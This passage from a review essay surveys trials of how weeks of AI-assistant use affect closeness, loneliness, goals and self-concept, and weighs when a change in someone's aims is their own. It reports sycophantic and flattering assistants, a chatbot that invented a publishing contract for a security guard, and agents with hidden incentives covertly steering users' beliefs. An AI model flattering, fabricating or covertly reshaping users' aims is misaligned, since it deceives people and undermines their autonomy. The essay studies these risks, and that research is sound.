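Nearly all this evidence concerns essays, entertainment and single decisions. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is more relevant to people's goals. It warns that models tend to favour AI in their advice, which could narrow what people study and which careers they pursue. But it examined only the models' answers, not what users did with them.

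The New Year experiment by Chi and colleagues involved 1,410 real personal goals, about half of them written by a single model. The model's goals varied much less in how well they met the SMART criteria, with a standard deviation of 0.14 compared with 0.60 for people's own. But similar scores don't necessarily mean similar goals, since a goal to run a marathon and a goal to reconcile with a brother could score the same.

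Chi and colleagues didn't report whether the model steered different people toward the same goals. Researchers could check by comparing the topics of the goals people chose themselves with the topics of those the model wrote. If people on their own chose to learn the accordion or move closer to a sister, while the model gave most of them exercise plans and savings targets, the variety of goals would have fallen. The effect on people's lives might be smaller, because participants acted on fewer of the goals the model wrote.

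## What changes over days and weeks of use?

People who talked to an AI model about their relationships on five consecutive days felt closer to it each day, whether or not it knew anything about them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran this trial at Google DeepMind to test the effect of personalisation. Their 992 participants talked to an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day about a set topic, such as how they show affection or a difficult conversation they needed to have.

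The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three assistants. The first started afresh every day. The second received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. The third used a profile based on a long survey about personality, work, values and goals, which everyone had filled in beforehand.

### Exposure and personalisation

Participants showed how close they felt to the assistant by choosing one of seven pictures of overlapping circles. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how deep the conversation was and whether they would act on the advice. The table gives the average rise from one day to the next, with the effect size (d) in brackets.

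| Rating | Daily rise without personalisation | Extra rise with memory | Extra rise with survey profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.15 (0.19) | 0.03 (0.03) | −0.02 (−0.02) |
| Depth of the conversation | 0.11 (0.12) | 0.04 (0.04) | −0.01 (−0.01) |
| Would act on the advice | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.02 (0.02) | 0.05 (0.05) |

Without personalisation, closeness rose by about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth, and personalisation did not significantly change that rise. Of the six estimated effects of personalisation, only the survey profile's effect on advice was statistically significant. Akbulut and colleagues therefore conclude that repeated exposure drove these changes more than personalisation did.

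The effect sizes look larger than they would in most studies because the researchers divided each change by the variation left after accounting for each person's own level and trend. For closeness, that variation was about 0.8 points. Studies more usually divide by the variation between people, which was around 2 points. Calculated that way, the whole week's rise in closeness is about 0.3 standard deviations.

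Participants rated both personalised assistants as much better tailored to them than the ordinary one (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the profile). But the assistant with memory never had more than four earlier conversations to draw on, so the trial is a weak test of what months of memory might do. Within the margin of error, memory could also add as much as about 0.09 points of closeness a day, more than half of the ordinary rise.

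### Disclosure, advice and reliance

A language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that participants revealed. The count rose by 0.16 a day (d = 0.13), and by a further 0.10 with memory (d = 0.08). People whose assistant had memory didn't rate their conversations as any deeper, so they may not have realised they were disclosing more. This result was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of tests they ran.

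On the first day, people with a personalised assistant were less willing to act on its advice than people with the ordinary one (d = −0.35 for the assistant with memory and −0.41 for the one with a profile). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice feels intrusive when an assistant seems to know someone too soon. That can't explain the result for the assistant with memory, because it had nothing to remember on the first day. As the researchers acknowledge, the personalised assistants also had different instructions from the ordinary one, which may have changed their advice.

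By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking the assistant for personal advice than asking a friend (by 0.62 points out of 7), an expert (0.66) or an acquaintance (1.26). These differences are adjusted for how comfortable they were with each at the start, and the effect sizes have the same values. The gap between the assistant and experts was 0.30 points smaller with the survey profile (d = 0.29).

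Akbulut and colleagues say that people in the other two groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The gaps are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the researchers changed one question. Before the trial they asked about AI chatbots in general, and afterwards they asked about the one participants had just used. The clerk could feel more at ease with an assistant she has got to know without feeling less at ease with her friends.

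To test reliance, the researchers asked participants for up to 20 uses for a paperclip and promised to pay for each workable one. A help window offered ten workable suggestions, such as resetting a router, and ten impossible ones, such as extending a wifi signal. People who had used personalised assistants accepted about as many impossible suggestions as everyone else (d = 0.05 for memory and 0.07 for the profile). Those whose assistant had memory accepted about half a workable suggestion more (d = 0.17), but this result was also exploratory. The task did not test whether people trust an assistant's opinion on personal matters, such as their marriage.

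### Why a rise over time may not be the assistant's doing

Everyone in the DeepMind trial talked to an assistant five times, so nobody can tell how much of the daily rise the assistants caused. A group's average can change during a study for several reasons:

change = time and repeated questions + the daily task + talking to any assistant + the features of this assistant

Suppose the clerk spends five evenings thinking about her marriage and feels readier to discuss it by Friday. Writing in a notebook might have had the same effect. The order of the topics could also matter. The researchers' list begins with what makes a healthy relationship and ends with an old hurt and a difficult conversation, so people who followed it would probably have shared more personal things as they went on, whoever was listening.

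Comparing versions of an assistant with and without memory is a good test of memory, but it can't detect effects that both versions share. Comparing assistant users with people who write a journal also captures the effect of using an assistant at all, and comparing them with people who carry on as usual adds the effect of regular writing. A group without AI couldn't rate its closeness to an assistant it had never used, but it could show whether people's comfort with their friends would have changed anyway. To measure the effect of the amount of use, researchers would have to randomise how many conversations people have.

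Some of the change may simply be familiarity. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their impressions of the chatbot moved closer to their impressions of their own companions. This study had no comparison group either.

### Warmer and more agreeable assistants

An assistant's manner seems to matter more than its memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much an assistant behaved like a friend. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers can add to or subtract from a language model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the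 model formal and distant.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to an assistant with one of five levels of warmth, to personal or political topics, and to an assistant with or without memory. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points.

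Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the warmer versions were 6.0 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose the assistant. They also became 5.8 points more inclined than users of the colder versions to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate trial with just one conversation per person, the assistant's warmth had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later. Weeks of conversation can therefore change what people want from AI, but these results don't show whether the same is true of what they want from work or family.

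Memory had little effect in this trial too. Participants easily noticed it, but it didn't change how much they liked the assistant or how well they felt. Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth creates an illusion of being known. Even without memory, people rated the warmer versions as 13 points more personalised.

None of this improved participants' well-being. The difference between warmer and colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health. People who discussed personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06). The personal-topics group was no better or worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the politics group was doing slightly better. However, the researchers recruited the one-conversation group separately, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations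 may differ from people who sign up for one.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* varied how much the AI agreed with users, rather than how warm it was. The study randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Over three weeks, people with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about topics like ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where uncritical agreement could do harm.

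People generally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from the assistant, but this preference was weaker among those who used the sycophantic version than among those who used the neutral one (by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, d = 0.19). The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70, d = 0.20), though they spent about as much time with others. They felt nearly as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. In the researchers' analysis, this accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

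These comparisons isolate the effect of agreement, but they don't show whether either version left people more or less satisfied than they would have been without AI, because the group without AI filled in surveys only at the beginning and end and gave no weekly ratings.

The trials also had different results on whether people feel more understood with repeated use. In the sycophancy trial, people felt better understood as the weeks went by, even though the assistant remembered nothing between conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, feeling understood and connected fell by 1.7 points a week. The conversations were shorter and the model was different, so the DeepMind finding that people feel closer with each conversation may not hold for other assistants or longer periods.

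### Heavy users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In the updated report, none of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of their assignment.

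That second result doesn't establish that heavy use harmed participants, because they chose how much to use the chatbot. In the week her father goes into hospital, the clerk might feel lonely, see less of her friends and talk to her assistant every night. Her use and her loneliness would rise together even if the assistant had no effect or helped a little. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about users who become isolated. The assistant may be contributing to their isolation, they may be turning to it because they are isolated, or both. A 12-month study of adults in four countries, described in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), suggests that both happen.

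In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik describe a much larger trial in France. They asked a randomly chosen half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and lowered satisfaction with life. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial included 12,365 people, and that those who talked to AI also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

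This makes it more plausible that heavy use caused some of the harm in Fang and colleagues' trial. It could also explain why comparisons between chatbots found so little, since a harm common to all of them would not show up in those comparisons. But people who talk to an AI because researchers asked them to may react differently from people who want to. The daily task might also have contributed, because dwelling on personal problems every day could make someone feel worse even without AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination.

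UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Some texted another student every day, some talked to a supportive chatbot and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. However, writing one sentence a day takes much less effort than talking to a chatbot.

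### Goals and self-concept

These results are mostly about how people felt and how they saw the assistant. The sycophancy trial came closer to measuring self-concept by having participants compare themselves with others. After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic version did not rate themselves significantly more favourably than people who used the neutral version, whether they compared themselves with the average person (d = 0.06) or with people they knew (d = 0.11). If agreement inflates people's opinions of themselves, the effect over three weeks was too small for this trial to detect.

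Akbulut and colleagues could have tested more directly whether users' values and goals changed. Their opening survey asked everyone to rate the importance of ten values from Schwartz's theory and of goals in areas such as career, relationships and health, but they used the answers to build the profiles and did not repeat the questions. Self-efficacy was the only belief about the self that they measured twice, and personalisation made no significant difference to it (d = −0.09 for memory and 0.00 for the profile).

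In *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, Fan and Liu interviewed 16 mildly or moderately distressed adults in China about changes in their self-concept. Participants talked to Baidu's Ernie Bot twice a week for four weeks. The share of their wording that overlapped with the chatbot's rose from 14.8% to 31.6%, and they scored higher on a scale of how well they made sense of difficult experiences (d = 0.76). One participant who was unsure about their career began journaling about paths they had never considered.

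This resembles what might happen to the clerk, but the study had no comparison group, and people who join a study while distressed often feel better a month later anyway. People can also borrow a chatbot's phrases without accepting its view of them.

| Study | Length | Participants | Comparison | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 992 adults | Assistant without personalisation | Closeness and disclosure rose in all groups; personalisation added little |
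| UBC | 2 weeks | 296 students | Texting a student; journal | Loneliness fell only among those who texted a student |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 3 weeks | 1,364 US adults | Neutral or challenging assistant; no AI | Less social satisfaction than with the neutral version |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,028 UK adults | Colder assistants; other topics; no memory | More attachment to warmer versions; no gain in well-being |
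| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 981 people | Other voices and topics | No significant effects of the assigned versions |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | 12,365 French adults | Carrying on as usual | More loneliness, less satisfaction with life |
| Hwang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 110 AI-companion users | None | A generic chatbot came to seem more like their own companion |
| Fan and Liu | 4 weeks | 16 adults in China | None | More of the chatbot's wording; difficult experiences made more sense |

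In the New Year experiment, researchers followed people's goals for two weeks, but a model had written those goals in a single session. Even four weeks may be too short to detect movement toward an ideal self, since a partner's affirmation predicted only slightly more movement six months later among the Chapel Hill couples.

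## When is a change in someone's aims their own?

If an assistant changes what a person wants, she may well approve of the change, because she now judges it by her new aims. So her approval isn't enough to show whether the change was her own.

Suppose the payroll clerk wants to be a nurse in January but, after months of talking to her assistant, decides in November on a business career instead. This could have happened in at least two ways. Perhaps the assistant gave her accurate information about both careers and suggested that she try working at her cousin's catering firm, where she spent six weekends and found that she loved running things. Or perhaps its developers had trained it on users' approval, so it praised her skill with numbers whenever she mentioned business and agreed with every worry she had about nursing, and she never tried either kind of work.

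By November, both the clerk who tried catering and the clerk who was flattered say they are glad they gave up nursing. Most people would call the first clerk's change her own and doubt whether the second clerk's was, but it is hard to explain why.

### Four ways of deciding

We could judge the change by what she wanted in January. This would protect her from an assistant that talked her out of her plans, and people sometimes want such protection. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food.

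But in January the clerk had never worked in a business. Her judgement then would rule out both changes, including the one that came from experience. An assistant that serves only a person's original aims can also trap them. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot encourages a user's unhealthy habits of thought because he endorsed them at the start, though he might have come to question them. A third example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. An assistant that served only this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

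Going by Alice's opinion in November lets her learn from experience, but it makes both changes acceptable. It also gives an assistant an incentive to make people easier to please. Alice's assistant might find that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content with fast food, though this would have horrified her when she made the original request. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on people's ratings resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

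The two clerks' aims matched each other at the start and at the end, so we can't use either the January opinion or the November one to distinguish their histories.

A more demanding standard is what the clerk would want after reflecting with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. This might separate the two cases, since the flattered clerk could change her mind on learning why the assistant praised her. But *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that these conditions already depend on what a person values. Someone who feels most herself when her emotions are strong may not accept that calm reflection reveals what she really wants. The ideally informed clerk is also hypothetical, so somebody has to guess what she would say, and an assistant making that guess could easily conclude that she would agree with it.

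The remaining option is to judge a change by how it came about, regardless of who approves of it. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor hold back legitimate ones. She holds that legitimacy depends largely on how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or reverse it. One of Ammann's characters comes to love jazz by going to concerts, because he suspects he is missing something. Another comes to love it because a cult brainwashes her. Ammann finds it harder to judge someone who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm supplies a stream of videos about it. The flattered clerk's case resembles this last one, since nobody forced her and she could have closed the app at any time.

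The fairness of a process doesn't determine how well it ends. The clerk who tried catering changed through a fair process but might be miserable in five years, and someone whose friend tricks her into attending an open day might find her vocation there. It is also hard to define a fair process without condemning ordinary upbringing, since children don't direct how their parents raise them. Even so, only this one of the four answers directly addresses the difference between the two clerks.

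### Wanting something you don't yet understand

A deeper problem with relying on informed reflection is that some of the information doesn't exist yet. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's account of transformative experience. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way, and some also change their preferences, values and sense of who they are. Nursing might do both. The clerk can read about night shifts and talk to nurses about them, but she can't know what sitting with a dying patient will be like for her, or what she will care about after ten years of nursing. Even if an assistant correctly estimated that she has an 80% chance of finishing the course, both would still be unknown.

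On Paul's account, people seem to make big changes without knowing what the result will be like. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes a more gradual process, which she calls aspiration, in which a person works toward a value that she only partly grasps. The clerk might have admired something about her father's nurses without being able to say what it was. By volunteering on a ward, she could come to understand it, or find that it wasn't what she had imagined.

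Aspiration explains how a change can belong to someone even if her earlier self could not have fully endorsed it: she had an inkling that something was worthwhile and worked to find out whether it was. This fits the clerk who spent six weekends catering. The idea is less helpful for judging a change while it is happening, because the flattered clerk also has a vague sense that business might suit her.

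Ji argues that AI systems can cut this process short by quickly turning a vague wish into a plan that looks coherent and achievable, before the person has found out what she would have to sacrifice for it or what else she might want. Ji borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People *opt* when they face a big decision as their own, aware of the life they are giving up. They *convert* when someone coerces them into a new outlook, and they *drift* when small steps commit them to a path before they notice. The "illusion of opting" is conversion or drift that looks like a real choice. The flattered clerk has probably drifted, though she could list her reasons for choosing business.

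Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems around his twelve-hour shifts. Over several months a chatbot praised the poems, then claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet an agent. The meeting never happened, and he printed more than 500 pages of the chats and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. The chatbot invented the contract, so this is mainly a case of false information. Cases in which the plan is accurate but comes too soon are harder for Ji's argument.

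*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone et al., 2026) describes how that could happen in an ordinary exchange. Suppose the clerk writes, "I'm fed up with payroll. What should I do?" and the assistant replies with a twelve-month plan for getting into business. It has carried out her request before she knew what she was asking for ("premature execution"). She feels relieved and stops thinking about why she was fed up ("false satisfaction"). From then on she compares every other idea with the plan ("anchoring").

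Asking more questions may not solve this. Jo and colleagues tested two existing methods for making models more collaborative. CollabLLM often still produced a polished answer too early, while Star-Gate tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. Both methods assume the user has a settled aim and has only left out some details.

These papers offer arguments and examples, but neither measured whether early plans change what people later want. In the New Year experiment, people acted on fewer of the goals that a model had written for them, so people given a finished plan may not adopt it. Some users do need a plan. A clerk who has wanted to be a nurse for ten years has already thought it through, and an assistant that keeps asking what draws her to nursing would only delay her.

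### What makes influence manipulative?

A natural objection to the flattered clerk's change is that the assistant manipulated her. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to make decisions. Their 2019 article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that the manipulator targets weaknesses in how the person decides. The clerk doubts her abilities, so praise works well on her. Persuasion differs from manipulation because it is open. Coercion differs because it leaves the person only one acceptable option, and she usually knows this.

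Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their work, argues that a victim of manipulation can remain fully autonomous, and that anyone who says manipulative technology reduces autonomy must support the claim with evidence. If this is right, showing that the assistant manipulated the clerk would not be enough to prove that her new aim isn't her own.

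*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they depend on four features. The table applies these features to the flattered clerk.

| Feature | In the clerk's case | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive: influencing people improved the system's score in training | Praise earned approval | A system may have an incentive and not act on it |
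| Intent: the influence is part of a systematic pattern that serves some objective | It praises her whenever she mentions business | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness: the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her | She takes the praise for an honest opinion | It is unclear how much she would have to know |
| Harm: she is worse off than she would have been | Perhaps she would have been happier nursing | Someone has to judge which life is better for her |

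The last row raises the original problem again. To say that the assistant harmed her by changing her aims, we need a standard for comparing the two lives, and we reach different conclusions depending on whether we use her January aims or her November aims.

Covertness is also a less reliable sign of manipulation than it seems. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts it as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire. People can see an attempt to influence them and still respond to it, as some of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did after reading the chatbot's secret instructions.

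### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues say that manipulators act intentionally. If an assistant has no intentions, then by their definition any manipulation must come from the people behind it, who may never have thought about nurses or caterers.

One way around this is to require less for someone to count as a manipulator. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite the philosopher Baron, who argues that a person can manipulate others without being aware of it, if they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A salesman who says whatever closes the sale fits this description even if he thinks of himself as friendly.

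Another approach is to define intent by behaviour. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system has intent when we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They don't claim that it has a mind, and they hold its designers responsible whatever it does. The definition is meant to separate accidents from patterns. If the assistant flattered the clerk once at random, that would be an accident, but if praise stopped working on her and the assistant found another way of keeping her on business, that would look much more like planning. Researchers could test this with simulated users who ignore praise.

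*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by a system as covertly steering someone toward an objective hidden from them. This definition doesn't mention intention. The paper cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term.

If we accept one of these looser definitions, a system can manipulate people without having intentions in any rich sense. Intent matters when deciding whom to blame and whether the same thing will happen to other users. But the clerk's new aim is no more her own if the flattery was accidental, because she heard the same praise and has just as little experience either way.

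### Letting the person set the terms

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They judge what is permissible by two kinds of preference that people have about their own preferences. A *meta-preference* concerns what someone wants to want. For example, the clerk may wish she cared less about status. A *preference-change preference* concerns how someone's wants come about. The clerk may be happy for an assistant to argue with her or show her unfamiliar jobs, but not to flatter her.

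This tests whether the process of change was fair by the person's own standards. It also fits a view discussed by Franklin and colleagues, that unconscious influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want. On this view, learning and deliberately working on one's character are acceptable.

But months of conversation could change these preferences too. The clerk might come to think that some flattery does her good. An assistant also shouldn't act on every such preference. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If the clerk once remarks that she wishes she were less attached to her home town, the assistant shouldn't take that as a reason to start weakening the attachment.

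### Why simple rules fail

Giving the assistant a simple rule about whose wishes to serve may not spare a developer these judgements. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each one either permits unwanted influence or forbids useful help.

As an invented example, suppose the clerk would stay in payroll without an assistant. The table rates a year of each life, in payroll and in business, from 0 to 10, both by her January aims and by the aims she would have if the assistant persuaded her to choose business.

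| A year in | By her January aims | By her business-minded aims |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 6 | 3 |
| Business | 2 | 9 |
| Payroll | 3 | 4 |

Judged by her January aims, nursing scores 24 points over four years and business scores 8. An assistant that served those aims would help her become a nurse, and would keep doing so even if she had good reasons to change her mind.

An assistant that served whatever aims she ended up with would compare 24 points for a woman who wants to nurse and does with 36 for a woman who wants a business career and has one. It would therefore talk her round. An assistant that added up her satisfaction year by year would do the same, because one bad year is a small price for three good ones:

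business: 2 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 29

nursing: 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24

If this assistant planned only two years ahead, it would compare 11 with 12 and leave her aims alone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove more generally that if a person's changed self would be more satisfied in the long run, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change her. But short-sighted planning causes problems too. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead will take into account the later loss of users' trust.

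The most cautious rule, which the paper proposes, allows an assistant to act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as what would happen without the assistant. By her January aims, four years of business score 8 and payroll scores 12, so the assistant may not help her go into business. By her business-minded aims, nursing scores 12 and payroll 16, so it may not help her become a nurse either. It has to leave her in payroll, and it rejects nursing only because of business-minded aims that she would never have unless the assistant talked her into them.

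The other rules have similar problems. An assistant could judge changes in a user's aims by the aims she would have developed without it, but then it could never help her improve on those. It could avoid changing her aims at all, which would leave it little to do. Or its developers could pick the aims they consider correct, but then they would be making the judgement the rule was meant to avoid.

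These small, constructed cases prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would. They also assume that an assistant knows exactly what people want and how that will change, and that a score of 9 means the same thing whichever of a person's selves gives it. The problem would be harder without the first assumption. Carroll, Foote and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without any such rule.

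### Should an assistant stay out of it?

Perhaps an assistant should help people discover their own values without trying to change them. One of the warning signs Sharma and colleagues used to pick out conversations for review was an AI telling users what they should prioritise or value. They contrasted giving moral verdicts with helping users clarify their own values.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, defends a similar view, that AI should ask questions as Socrates did and leave the judgement to the user. Koralus also responds to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that steering is inevitable. Writing about "nudges" such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, Sunstein argued that every choice has to be presented in some form and that the form affects what people choose. Koralus replies that many choices come out about the same however they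 are worded. And even where some form is unavoidable, nobody has to design it to produce a result, just as the layouts of many old cities developed gradually without a planner.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take the opposite starting point. They review research suggesting that people don't carry around a finished set of preferences. They form them by acting, using tools and dealing with others, and even a question about what someone prefers can affect the answer. An assistant that talks to the clerk every week will therefore influence what she wants, and developers should measure that influence and limit it in the open. One of the limits that Kanwal and Tran propose is

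gap at time *t* = distance between her expected aims with this assistant and with a chosen baseline

sum of the gaps ≤ an agreed limit

Suppose the clerk would rate helping others at 8 out of 10 in each of three months without the assistant, but rates it at 7, 6 and 5 with it. The gaps of 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6, so a limit of 5 would rule this change out. The limit would also rule out a change of the same size that came from her weekends at the catering firm, if the assistant had suggested them, because the formula measures only how much she changed.

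Kanwal and Tran add four further conditions. An assistant shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against her deeper commitments, or make her more mistaken about facts that affect what she wants. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. She should also endorse the result at the end. The last condition has the same weakness as going by her opinion in November, since the flattered clerk would meet it. Their paper is a sketch that doesn't settle how large the limits should be or what baseline to use. They also acknowledge that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when their present course involves something like addiction.

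The experiments support Kanwal and Tran on the narrow question of whether an assistant can be neutral. Even the models that Rahman and colleagues told to stay neutral briefly shifted people's priorities. Questions can also push people, as when the career agent in Nepal and colleagues' study kept asking undecided people to choose.

However, the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify aiming at a particular result. A teacher inevitably influences her pupils, but parents would still object if she recruited their children to her political party. The two positions are therefore compatible for most conversations. An assistant could refrain from telling the clerk what to value while its developers tracked the shifts that happened anyway.

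Some users have aims that are bad for someone. Suppose a man's ideal is to be a husband whose wife obeys him. If the assistant tells him that this is wrong, its reply meets Sharma and colleagues' criteria for review. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and health services already shape some preferences deliberately, and think this can be justified. If assistants may do this too, somebody has to decide which aims they may try to change. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. This is more promising than leaving the decision to one company, though people who disagree about marriage will probably disagree about what a good assistant should say to this man.

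### Checks that most of these views accept

Despite these disagreements, most of the views above would support the checks below. The check about turning back also fits the definition of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which requires that people can change their goals as well as set and reach them.

| Check | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Would the influence have worked if she had known how and why it was happening? | Some influence works on people who know about it, and developers may not understand it themselves |
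| Did she have accurate information, drawbacks included? | No information can tell her what the new life will be like for her |
| Did she have the time and opportunity to try out the new aim and compare it with others? | Some people know their minds quickly, and others can't afford to experiment |
| Could she have stopped, and can she still turn back? | People who drift never use the chance, and some worthwhile choices, such as having a child, are permanent |
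| Did she approve beforehand, along the way and long afterwards? | Her earlier self may not have understood the new aim, and the influence may have produced her later approval |

The clerk who tried catering passes the first four checks, although her January self might have objected. The flattered clerk could have stopped at any time and is happy with the result, but she probably fails the first three checks. She may not know this in November, because she remembers the praise as good advice.

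## How could helpful and harmful influence be told apart over months?

As with couples, researchers would need to record, before the conversations began, who people wanted to become. Nobody has run a study with all the required parts, but researchers have tried most of them separately.

### Before the first conversation

The study would recruit adults who are considering a change in their work, studies or relationships and haven't yet discussed it with an assistant. Each person would list the six most important parts of their ideal self in their own words, as the Chapel Hill couples did. They would then rate about 20 attributes from 0 to 10, once for how they are now and once for how they want to be. Rusbult and colleagues filmed conversations about ideals that people hadn't achieved but probably would within five to ten years. An eight-month study would need ideals that people could approach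 sooner.

Other records would help check these ratings. Three friends of each participant would rate what the participant is like now, without knowing which assistant, if any, the participant had. In January, participants would also name a few steps that an outsider could verify, such as applying to a nursing school, because by summer they might pick steps toward a different aim.

Finally, participants would say which kinds of influence they would accept.

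### Assigning assistants at random

Researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of six groups for six months.

| Group | What people do | What the group helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | Discuss their plans with an assistant in its usual settings | What users experience now |
| Ideal-focused assistant | Talk to one that knows their January list, encourages them and challenges them | Whether deliberate affirmation works |
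| Steering assistant A | Talk to one that encourages calm, tact and ambition | Whether people's ideals follow the assistant's |
| Steering assistant B | Talk to one that encourages calm, frankness and contentment | Whether ideals follow a different assistant elsewhere |
| Journal | Write about the same topics | What reflection does without AI |
| Usual life | Carry on as before | What would have changed anyway |

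The comparison uses two steering assistants because people's ideals can drift for many reasons. If both groups came to want more ambition, the cause might be their age or the economy. If one group came to want more ambition and the other less, the assistants would be the likely cause.

Part of this design has a precedent in PEACH, a smartphone chatbot that coached people for three months toward a personality change they had chosen, which is close to affirmation. The trial, planned in *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018), compared coaching with a waiting list. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) report in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* that coached people described more change than those on the waiting list. Friends, relatives and partners also saw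 some change in people who wanted more of a trait, but not in people who wanted less of one. People on a waiting list may put off changing because they expect help later, so it would be better not to promise the usual-life group an assistant.

Coders who don't know the users' ideals or groups would read a sample of transcripts and rate the level of each attribute that the assistant seemed to encourage. Together, these ratings form the assistant's profile. They would show whether the steering assistants behaved as planned and what the ordinary assistant encourages without instructions to steer.

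The coded profile is less useful for establishing cause because users shape it. If the clerk asks for help becoming more ambitious, her assistant will encourage ambition. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li and colleagues point out that the assistant can also influence the user, whose next message may partly reflect its earlier replies. To test causation, researchers should therefore use the profile they assigned.

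Coders also need to know when each message was sent. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, compare a user who shows signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation with a user who does so once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is similar, but the second pattern may be more worrying. Ten messages about resigning sent in one evening could reflect a bad day at work, while one a month suggests a lasting wish to leave.

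### How the same gap can close in different ways

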